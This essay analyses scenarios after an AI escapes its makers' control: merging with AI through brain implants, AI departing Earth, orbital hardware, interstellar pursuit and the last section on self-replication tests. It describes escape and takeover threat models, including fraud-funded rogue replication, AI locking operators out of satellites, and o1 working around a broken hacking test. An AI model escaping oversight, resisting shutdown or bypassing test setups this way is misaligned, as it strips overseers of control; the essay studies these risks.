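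Waiting would put the escaped copy at a new disadvantage, however. Its makers would keep training better models on large clusters, while it would have only the computing power it could rent or steal. Its chance of success might shrink over time, in which case it would do better to act early, while it was still weak.

Separation does not give an AI the motive. A thief could put stolen weights on a server abroad, and that copy would be out of its makers' reach without having wanted anything. Anyone who argues that separation leads to disaster is therefore assuming the first premise, and usually the second as well, because an AI that escaped on its own would first have had to get past the people watching it.

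Separation also does not bring a decisive strategic advantage. An AI on rented servers still needs electricity and working processors, and Amodei's botnet would be a disaster that people could survive and fight. Some time would pass between an AI getting away and becoming unbeatable, and the claim that the first failure is the last depends on how much. People will have time to practise hunting the first AI to escape if it is weak, but they may not have long enough to find it if it can already recruit allies and design weapons.

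## The view that people should merge with it

Some people would rather humanity merge with an escaped AI than remain separate and try to stop it. They reason that even if humans can't control a greater mind, they might become part of it.

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman calls a merge between people and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He assumes that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so he wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, humans may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then does nothing more.

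Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, is more concerned with speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that people have "a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow, and that a fast link to the brain would let them be "symbiotic with AI". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a merger for decades. He would want one even if AI posed no danger, because he thinks the whole point of humans is to expand who they are. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a brain-interface start-up, and said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

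"Merging" can mean a fast link between a brain and an AI, the gradual replacement of brain functions by machines, or whole brain emulation, which is a computer copy of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Altman doesn't choose between these in his essay, and he even allows for a merge in which everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot.

### A fast link

A brain–computer interface lets a computer read signals from the brain or write signals to it. In the most precise kind, surgeons place electrodes beside neurons in an area that controls the hand or the mouth, and the electrodes pick up the neurons' electrical pulses. The patient attempts a movement many times while a program matches the pulses to the attempt. The program can then turn new pulses into cursor movements or words. Writing to the brain, which uses small currents to make neurons fire, is much cruder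 because nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to convey a particular thought.

Neuralink had 21 participants by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which summarises the company's announcements. Several of them controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. By late November there were a little over 30 participants, and US regulators had cleared a larger trial of safety and effectiveness, according to the news digest AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). The participants have severe paralysis and use the implant in place of a mouse, so none of them has merged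 with an AI in Altman's sense.

Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. Zheng and Meister cite one that reached 62 words a minute, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78 in 2023. Both got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the university's Davis campus got more than 97 per cent of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000, but its patient conversed at only about 32 words a minute. All three speeds are below the 160 words a minute that is comfortable for a spoken presentation.

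Newer companies want to avoid opening the skull. Altman's company, Merge Labs, started in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules, and would read the brain indirectly from changes in blood flow, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026). Blood flow responds to neural activity only after a second or more, so the link would be slow unless the molecules supply a quicker signal. Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles and then wear a cap with magnetic coils to control the particles. It has experimented on mice, and Oreskovic describes the cap it has shown as a nonfunctional mock-up.

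### Ten bits a second

How much a better link would help depends partly on how fast people take in and give out information. Zheng and Meister estimate this speed by counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, an advanced typist writes two words a second, at about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

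Slow fingers don't seem to be why people process information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. One record-holder took in the scramble, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, before starting to solve it. Most of the activities that Zheng and Meister review fall between 5 and 50 bits a second, while the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits a second.

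Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech carries about 39 bits a second across very different languages. Zheng and Meister put listening to English at only 13 bits a second. Much of the gap seems to come from how the bits are counted, because Coupé and colleagues measure how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, while a listener can also use the rest of the conversation to predict it.

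An ordinary 100-gigabit link between computers in a data centre carries ten billion times as much data as a person at 10 bits a second.

| Channel | Bits a second | Time to carry what the 100-gigabit link carries in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant at 62 words a minute | about 5 | about 600 years |
| Skilled typing | 10 | about 320 years |
| Speech, by the higher estimate | 39 | about 80 years |
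| Home broadband | 100 million | 17 minutes |
| Data-centre link | 100 billion | 1 second |

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because the human figures count only meaningful choices, while the link's figure counts every bit, including the millions that a video call uses to show the background. But even if only one bit in a million on the link were meaningful, the link would still be ten thousand times faster than the typist.

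### The brain as the bottleneck

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would lead to superhuman minds. Surgery carries risks, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a screen. His main objection is that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. An implant would send more data to a mind that can't think about everything it already receives. It also couldn't simply copy thoughts from one head to another, because each brain stores meaning in its own way.

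Comparing bonobos with humans is a rough test of whether bandwidth limits ability. Serruya points out in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that the two species have effectively the same bandwidth into and out of the brain, yet their abilities differ enormously.

Musk would presumably answer that the problem is output, because people feel that they think far more than they can say. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the "Musk illusion". Someone who could think any of a thousand things in the next second may feel as if they are thinking all of them, but the thoughts come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

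That prediction goes a little beyond the evidence, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, grants that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist and that nobody has measured it. He still expects diminishing returns. More electrodes record more neural activity, and better decoding extracts more from it, but a speaker can reject a word that is active in the brain's language system. The person must therefore recognise a decoded thought as their own and decide to express it, and at some point the time this takes limits the speed of the link.

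Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, defends fast links on other grounds. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The decision carries one bit of information, but the player also sees the picture, feels the ball and corrects the throw, and nobody would play just for the one bit. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but such implants wouldn't help anyone keep up with a superintelligence. Angle himself remarks that, on Zheng and Meister's figures, human thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

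### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Some supporters accept that remark and build on it. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a slide presentation, describes a person whose machine part begins far weaker than the biological part, matches it as bandwidth rises, then overtakes it. In this scenario, market pressure and the risk from AI eventually push people to drop the biological part. The presentation argues that "it's all still you" because a bicycle or a keyboard also becomes part of whoever uses it.

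In principle, engineers would build a device that responds to every input as a small piece of brain tissue does, replace the tissue with it, and repeat the process elsewhere in the brain. Supporters hope the person would stay awake and remain the same person throughout.

So far, medical devices have replaced only cells at the edge of the nervous system. A cochlear implant, for example, takes over from damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulates the hearing nerve directly. Deeper in the brain, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) improved the recall of epilepsy patients by stimulating the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, in patterns derived from each patient's own successful recall, but their device assisted living tissue rather than replacing it. No existing device can replace the parts of the brain that people reason with, and a replacement would have to change with experience,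 as the tissue does.

### Copying a whole brain

An emulation would leave the biological brain behind in one step. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain. An emulation must produce them through the same internal dynamics, and a "whole brain" must include at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume.

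Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin slices or swell it in a gel, and photograph it in enough detail to see every connection between neurons. Software would trace the wiring, and researchers would add rules for how each neuron responds and changes. The process destroys the brain, and no method for scanning a living one comes close to that level of detail.

In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Nobody has fully mapped a mouse brain, which has 70 million. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing of its neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, though better software should reduce the second figure. One of the largest detailed maps of human brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of cortex,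 roughly a millionth of a brain.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Researchers have had the complete wiring of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly four decades, but the most advanced model of it crawls and can't learn, according to the online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. The essay, written with help from an AI model, estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end processors, mostly for their memory. At the middle of that range, one per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. These figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for most of humanity to merge with AI this way. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

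### Joining an AI that has already got away

People who want to merge with an AI usually picture one that its makers still run. If the AI is already on hardware people cannot reach, merging would require a communication channel, the AI's consent and a way to bridge the difference in speed between the AI and a human. The person would also have to survive the change.

A channel is the easiest of these to supply. An AI on hijacked computers would already be on the internet, and one in space could use radio, with a delay that grows with distance. People might have nowhere to send a signal only if the AI ran on hardware that nobody recognised as a computer. But a link deep enough for merging would expose far more than an exchange of messages. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, a tool that extracts information from signals a device gives off incidentally. The implant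 might pick up a word that someone has suppressed or an emotion they haven't admitted to. If the link can also write to the brain, the AI could alter those states, and people would have no comparable access to the AI.

Getting the AI to consent to a merge is harder. Hudson (2017) objected in *We're not in the merge* that Altman's account "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". While an AI depends on people for power, parts and repairs, they can trade these for its cooperation. Once it needs nothing from them, it would have to want the merge for its own reasons. Altman's argument from conflict doesn't provide one, because an AI that expected to win a conflict could do so and avoid sharing power. An AI that cared about human welfare might agree to merge, but people would then have much less reason to merge with it for safety.

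The difference in speed would make even a willing partnership awkward. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a ten-second wait for an answer would be like a wait of nearly three hours for a person. The AI could slow down, as programs do in tournaments of the video game StarCraft against humans, but the organisers impose that limit. It could instead act between answers and send the person summaries, but the person would then know only what the summaries contained. A biological brain can't speed up to match. An emulation could in principle run faster on better hardware, although the estimate of tens of thousands of processors covers only normal speed.

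### Whether the person survives

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) opens its discussion of identity with a machine on Earth that scans and destroys a traveller's body, while another on Mars builds an exact replica. The replica remembers the traveller's life and continues it. Parfit asks whether the traveller has arrived or died.

In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive but with a damaged heart that will soon fail, and he talks to his replica on Mars. Both remember walking into the machine, but they are two people, so they can't both be the person who did. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is being connected to someone in the future by memory, intention and character, rather than being identical to them. Such connections come in degrees. He thinks having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even when the original dies.

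Destructive brain scanning resembles Parfit's machine, except that the copy would be inexact. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, if researchers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulation might come to differ from the original much as someone changes under long-term medication. It would be recognisably similar but have altered emotions and personality. By Parfit's standard that would count as partial survival, and many people might accept it if the alternative were death.

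The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried about merging. In *Artificial You* (2019) she examines the idea, common among supporters, that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable hardware. She too notices that a scanner could leave the original alive, and she takes this as a reason to doubt that copying the pattern moves the person. To remain the same person, someone may have to follow a continuous path through space and time, which a copy in a computer does not do. Someone who uploaded to survive might therefore die and leave a convincing double.

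Schneider points out that gradual replacement, though it keeps the path continuous, may still change the pattern beyond what a person can survive, and nobody knows where that limit lies. She also thinks it is an open question whether silicon can support consciousness. One test would be to replace a small part of a brain with a chip and ask whether the patient's experience had diminished. Until people know more, she advises them to be humble about what they are and cautious about irreversible steps.

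Asking the emulation whether it had survived would not show whether Parfit or Schneider was right, since an accurate copy would sincerely say yes in either case. On both accounts, the claim that "it's all still you" becomes hard to defend once the machine part has grown large enough. If most of the thinking happens in a system whose goals and memories never came from the original person, Parfit's connections are only a small part of the whole, and the person may have passed Schneider's limit long before.

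### Driver or passenger

A person who survived merging with an AI might still have no say in what it does. Angle distinguishes between driving and riding along in discussing AI "copilots" for robotic limbs, which make movement easier but reduce the user's agency. The same distinction applies to merging with a superintelligence, where far more is at stake.

Low bandwidth alone doesn't rule out control. The head of a company directs thousands of people with a few sentences a day, and an order to stop takes only one bit. Directing a company this way works because employees usually follow orders and the head can check whether they did. A merged person would need the AI part to accept correction (what researchers call corrigibility), and would need to understand enough to know what to correct. Suppose the AI part made a million choices a second and the person could approve one. The other 999,999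 would go ahead unseen, and if the AI part chose which one to show, it would largely decide what the person had a say in.

Chess offers a small precedent. Teams of a human and a program once beat the best programs playing alone, and enthusiasts took this as a model for working with AI. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves. The human can still overrule the program, but doing so usually leads to a worse result. A merged person in that position might voluntarily give up control through a series of decisions that were each sensible.

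Another difficulty is that a link which writes to the brain could change what the person wants. If it led them to approve of the AI's choices, their approval would not be evidence that those choices were good.

Altman believed in 2017 that the merge had already begun. His evidence was that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He also describes his own difficulty in resisting. If that is an early merge, people were not in control of it when it began.

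### Merging first

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for speeding up the fusion of people and machines, because it is hard to see how humans will otherwise keep their collective grasp on the world. Merging while the makers can still switch the AI off would avoid several of the problems above. The makers could choose a cooperative system and limit its speed. They could also test the link on a few volunteers and disconnect it if those people began to change in ways their families didn't recognise. Merging gradually would allow time to answer some of Schneider's questions, as long as each step was reversible.

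The problem with merging is that the technology would probably arrive too late. Yudkowsky and Soares favour research on human enhancement, but their answer to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* is "No". They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but argue that racing cars come first. The current state of the technology supports them, since implants have reached only a few dozen people and most restore abilities that healthy people already have. Even if very capable AI arrived tomorrow and helped with the research, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the first human emulation would take about another year at least, because the chemistry, scanning and animal trials can't all happen at once.

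A successful merge would not protect everyone else either. A company could join its volunteers to one well-behaved system while a competitor's system, merged with nobody, escaped. The merged people might also become dangerous. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an emulated person would be "both very powerful" and "disconnected from humanity", even if they kept mostly human values. They would also be a file that could run on any large enough set of machines, including machines its makers could not switch off.

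## The view that it would leave, and hardware in space

A merger would require an AI that wanted people's company. Some writers instead expect that an AI beyond human reach would lose interest in people and leave. People would then have no need to stop it or merge with it, and would lose only an expensive machine. The best-known versions of this view are works of fiction, but each contains an argument.

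### Departures in fiction

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem tells the story of Golem XIV, a supercomputer that the Pentagon builds to help fight wars. Golem prefers philosophy and gives lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A more powerful machine, Honest Annie, wants nothing to do with people. A few hours after Golem's last lecture, both machines draw a burst of electricity and then fall silent for good. Golem's hardware stays where it was, but investigators find damage inside it, and most of them think the machines caused it deliberately so that nobody could revive them.

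*Golem XIV*, a page on Lem's official website, calls the departure "inexplicable", but the researcher who narrates the ending gives a physical reason, which is that the machines had grown as far as they could on a planet. In its last lecture, Golem describes minds that compress their matter to think faster, until they become small stars and then fall into black holes. They may find a way out of the universe there, or they may be destroying themselves.

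In the story, Golem does no harm because it considers violence senseless, much as a geometer would think it crazy to make triangles fit by force. Honest Annie does not share this view. When a terrorist group tries to blow up both machines, its brakes jam, its members fall ill, and four of them die in an explosion. The narrator suspects Annie and compares her to someone swatting flies. Cutting off the electricity would not disable her, because she generates her own. People are safe only because the machines leave before the conflict gets worse.

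For months, the terrorists think Golem's silence is a trick. They are wrong, but their suspicion is reasonable, because an AI that had left would look the same from outside as one waiting for a better opportunity. Lem said that the views in the book were generally his own, but that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) gives a more personal reason for leaving. A lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. She and the other operating systems upgrade themselves so that they no longer need matter to run on. Theodore then learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to reading a book she loves, in which the words are now so far apart that she lives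 in the spaces between them. The upgrade is fantasy, but a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than people would indeed spend nearly all of any conversation waiting.

That may explain why an AI would stop talking to people, but not why it would leave. A fast mind could answer people with a tiny part of its attention, as Samantha does for most of the film *Her*. A program moves to another computer by sending a copy, and the original keeps running until somebody deletes it, so an AI that wanted to see the stars could travel to them and also remain on Earth.

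### Smart's inner space

The futurist John Smart proposed something close to Golem's lecture as a scientific hypothesis. His paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) compares the universe to a growing organism. Much of an organism's growth is unpredictable, but a few things happen reliably, which is why identical twins look alike. Smart proposes that advanced civilisations do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter, and that this reliably takes them into what he calls "inner space" and eventually into something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he still describes advanced intelligence as possibly "developmentally-fated" to go there.

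This would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Smart suggests that the others have gone inward, and that they avoid sending messages because a message would make the civilisations that received it more alike. He proposes two tests. If he is right, radio leakage from young civilisations should reliably stop as each one develops minds that no longer depend on biology. Astronomers should also find fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy, because older civilisations there would already have left.

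The reasoning about density has a basis in physics, because signals can't travel faster than light. Light crosses a chip 3 centimetres wide in a tenth of a billionth of a second, but takes about 42 thousandths of a second to travel the width of the Earth, some 400 million times as long. Delays like this would slow communication between the parts of a mind spread across a planet, so a mind that wanted to think quickly would have good reason to be small.

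Density alone doesn't raise the total amount of computing, however. *Black Hole Computers* considers an "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter in a litre of space that turns all its mass into energy for computing. Quantum mechanics limits the number of operations a second to about 4*E*/*h*, where *E* is the energy and *h* is Planck's constant. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives roughly 10⁵¹ operations a second. Compressing the same kilogram leaves *E* unchanged, so the operations happen closer together but the limit on their number stays the same.

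A mind at these limits would need more matter to do more computing. A black hole of twice the mass would compute about twice as fast and have four times the memory, if information can get out of it. This need for matter is a reason to doubt that an AI would leave harmlessly. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. An AI that wanted to become as dense and powerful as possible might therefore start with the Sun, and perhaps the planets.

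Smart's hypothesis also requires every civilisation to leave ordinary space. He calls those that stay "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. But a single exception that spread outward could fill a galaxy, and he offers an analogy with biology but no mechanism that would prevent this. The silence of the sky doesn't settle the matter, because we would also detect nothing if other civilisations were extremely rare or had never existed.

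### A little sunlight

People who expect an AI to leave often add that it would not need Earth, since the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky gave the main reply in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. They would have to leave a hole in the shell to keep Earth alive.

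The hole would let through about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *r* at distance *d*, so it receives π*r*² / 4π*d*² of the light, where *r* is 6.4 million metres and *d* is 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Similarly, the small size of the loss wouldn't give an AI a reason to leave the hole, and an AI with no interest in people would have slightly more energy for its own goals without it.

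Yudkowsky then considers whether people could buy the sunlight. Comparative advantage is the economic finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make its hot dogs and buns without trade, and a less productive one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation only compares trading with not trading. It assumes that both countries continue to exist, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger one takes the weaker one's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. To buy the sunlight, people would have to produce more with it than the AI could, by the AI's own standards, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that.

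Yudkowsky also argues that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a serious problem for the idea that a superintelligence would leave, because even if most of them did, developers would keep building new ones until one stayed and worked. Yudkowsky also thinks that the persistence companies train into AI systems makes them less likely to stop when they have enough. His evidence is a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that the target computer had failed to start. The model found another way in through a mistake in the test's setup, started the target itself and retrieved the answer.

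The o1 example shows persistence within one assignment, which is very different from wanting the whole Sun. But the argument about selection assumes only that developers want useful systems and continue to build them.

### How much regard would be enough

Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* is about superintelligences that don't care about people at all. A commenter on the essay accepts its argument if superintelligences are that indifferent. Much of the disagreement is about whether they are likely to be.

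If the AI cares about people even slightly, it matters that sparing them would take so little of its resources. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to people could leave Earth all its sunlight and have more than half of that billionth left over. Keeping people alive would take far less. Yudkowsky calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food with sunlight would take much more. He asks why the solar system would need to be large if developers could make an AI care. One answer is that they might succeed only partly. A weak concern for people would not protect them if Earth were the AI's only source of energy, but it might if Earth were a negligible part of what the AI had.

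The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI with many different preferences might well spend a tiny share of its resources on the beings that already exist. Humans do this for some animals, with nature reserves and zoos. The comparison is only partly comforting, since most animals live in neither, and an AI that liked people might still treat them in ways they would not enjoy, such as keeping only a few thousand of them or changing them into something it liked better.

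Trade might also work better than Yudkowsky allows if it happened while the AI still depended on people, because they could ask for guarantees about what happened afterwards. Those guarantees would be hard to enforce once the AI could make its own hardware without people. It could then break its promises without losing anything, unless it cared about keeping them or expected to deal with someone else who cared whether it had.

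Timing is a bigger problem for the hope that an AI would spare Earth because Earth is such a small part of its resources. That would be true only after the AI had spread through the solar system. Before then, nearly everything it has would be on Earth, including the mines and factories it would need to leave. It would also have a reason to worry about the people it left behind, because they could build a rival. An AI might therefore do the most harm before it has enough resources elsewhere to spare Earth easily.

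### Computers already in orbit

For now, it is people who put AI hardware in space. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor normally used in data centres. The satellite ran Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and trained a very small language model on Shakespeare. The H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, far too little for the largest models. The company planned a more powerful satellite for late 2026.

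Google's Project Suncatcher would use many satellites as a single computer. The company plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite firm Planet by early 2027. In the project's published design, 81 satellites exchange data by laser while flying in a cluster two kilometres across, at an altitude of about 650 kilometres. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres.

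Companies plan to run processors in orbit because electricity is easier to get there. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and its operator doesn't need land or have to wait for a grid connection. None of these plans is meant to put an AI out of reach. The operator sends encrypted commands by radio and can shut down a processor in orbit as it would one in a data centre on the ground. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a regulator could order a shutdown.

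That changes if an AI takes control of the satellite's software and ignores the operator, because nobody can go there to unplug it. Many spacecraft have a separate circuit that recognises a few emergency commands without going through the main computer, and builders could use one to cut the power to the AI's processors. This would fail if the AI had obtained the keys and used them to lock the operator out. Governments could also jam the satellite's radio, which would isolate the AI without turning it off.

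Weapons are a last resort. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites. Russia's test in 2021 produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, which endangered everyone's satellites. A government might accept that much debris to destroy one satellite, but it couldn't destroy a million satellites this way.

### Heat and replacements

A computer in space is harder to cool than one on the ground, even though space is cold, because no air or water carries the heat away. The satellite has to radiate it instead. A surface radiates power *P* = εσ*AT*⁴, where *A* is its area, *T* is its temperature above absolute zero, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. A good panel at 20°C radiates about 375 watts per square metre from each side.

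A ten-kilowatt server, enough to run a large model, would need about 13 square metres of panel radiating heat from both sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.3 square kilometres, and somewhat more to shed the heat that the panels absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Hotter panels could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the temperature. The size of these panels doesn't make orbital computing impossible, since the solar panels would have to be even larger. But a large computer in orbit would be hard to hide, because telescopes and radar can see its panels and it glows in infrared while it is working.

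Hardware in space would also wear out. Google tested its processors with a proton beam and found that the memory was the most sensitive part, but problems appeared only after nearly three times the radiation dose the company expects over a five-year mission. That margin is enough for five years, but the hardware would still need replacing eventually. If SpaceX kept a million satellites in orbit and each lasted five years, it would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day.

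If the satellites had been launched at a steady rate and the launches then stopped, half of them would be past their design life after two and a half years and all of them after five, though some would work for longer. At around 500 kilometres, drag from the thin upper atmosphere also brings down satellites that have run out of fuel, usually within years. At 2,000 kilometres, they would stay up for thousands of years, long after they had stopped working. People could therefore outlast an AI in orbit by refusing to launch anything for it, if they controlled all the rockets and the AI did not leave a copy on the ground.

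### Signal delay

The further away the hardware is, the longer people wait for a response. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip takes twice the distance divided by that speed.

| Where the AI is | Distance from Earth | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, directly overhead | 550 km | 0.004 seconds |
| Geostationary orbit | 36,000 km | 0.24 seconds |
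| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 55 million km | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its furthest | 400 million km | 45 minutes |

The signal delay to orbit hardly matters to a person, and even the delay to the Moon allows an awkward conversation. But an operator watching an AI on Mars would see events up to 22 minutes late, and a command to stop would take as long again to arrive. If the AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a 45-minute round trip would be like a month to it. About every two years, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars and interrupts communication for around two weeks.

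The signal delay would hinder the AI as well. An AI on Mars couldn't control robots on Earth in real time or respond quickly to what people did there. To do either, it would need a copy on Earth that could act alone, which people could then try to find.

### A chase between the stars

If the AI left the solar system, people would have to send something after it. Suppose the AI leaves in a craft travelling at 10 per cent of the speed of light, and a pursuing craft leaves ten years later at 11 per cent. By then the first craft is one light-year away. The pursuer gains one hundredth of a light-year each year, so it catches up after 100 years, 11 light-years from Earth.

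A pursuer would catch the first craft *v*₁*h* / (*v*₂ − *v*₁) years after its own launch, where *v*₁ is the first craft's speed, *v*₂ is the pursuer's speed and *h* is the head start in years. The difference in speed matters more than the speed itself. If the first craft travelled at 10 per cent of light speed and had a ten-year head start, a pursuer would need 50 years at 12 per cent of light speed, but only ten at 20 per cent. At 10 per cent or less, it would never catch up while the first craft kept going.

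It may therefore be better to wait and build a faster craft than to leave at once. *SETI in 2022* (2024) describes a paper in which Smith weighs how advanced a probe is against when it leaves, and argues that the first probe to reach a star might be the most advanced. If the AI were heading for the nearest star, 4.25 light-years away, it would arrive after 42.5 years. A pursuer that left ten years later at 20 per cent of light speed would arrive about 11 years before the AI. One at 11 per cent would arrive about six years after it, which might be long enough for the AI to build something.

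All these speeds are far beyond current technology. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, less than 0.006 per cent of the speed of light. Accelerating one kilogram to 10 per cent of light speed would take 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules even with no losses, as much as a large power station produces in five days. The pursuer would also need a way to slow down at the other end, unless it was meant to collide with its target.

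The pursuer would also have to work without help from Earth. A question sent from 11 light-years away would take 22 years to get an answer, so people would have to rely on a second AI, also out of their reach, to find the first, recognise it and decide what to do.

### If it makes copies

Catching one craft would achieve little if the AI had built more in the meantime. Writers on the Fermi paradox have long considered probes that land, make copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on to other stars. If each probe built two others, the tenth generation would contain 1,024 new probes. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) raises the worry that such machines would eventually escape the control of the species that launched them, and considers whether this worry might make a civilisation reluctant to use them.

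People might respond by sending hunters that could also copy themselves. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) uses predator-prey equations from biology to examine a related case, in which copying errors produce a new kind of probe that no longer recognises the originals as its own and consumes them as raw material. The model suggests that these predators could not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen any. Predators in such models tend to decline when prey become scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Hunters designed by people might do better because they could live on something other than their prey, but nobody could recall these self-copying machines either.

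Even the distance between galaxies might not stop an advanced AI from spreading. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that humanity could probably launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe in the foreseeable future. The project would take modest resources for a civilisation that already spanned the stars, because each probe could be small and build whatever it needed on arrival. The universe is expanding, so faster probes can reach galaxies that slower ones never will. According to *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent.

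These figures give an AI that wanted resources a reason to set out early, since some galaxies move out of range while it waits, but no reason to leave the solar system alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's project would get its energy from the Sun, and the six hours in their title are how long the Sun would have to shine to power the launches. An AI following this plan would leave in the sense that its copies went everywhere, but it would first build the kind of solar collectors that Yudkowsky fears.

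## Whether an AI can keep running on machines its makers do not control

An AI that set out for other stars would first have to get onto a second computer on Earth and keep running there. Researchers have tested parts of this since 2023, and the results have changed quickly. Nearly all the tests measure whether a model can get onto a new machine. Whether people could still stop it depends more on whether it could stay there when they tried to remove it, which very few tests measure.

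### The first tests

METR tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2023 and found it ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, describes how more capable agents might earn money, spend it on computing power and use that to run more copies of themselves. METR estimated that if such agents captured 5 per cent of the business email fraud market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If a data-centre processor rents for $3 an hour, $200 million would pay for about 7,600 of them running continuously for a year.

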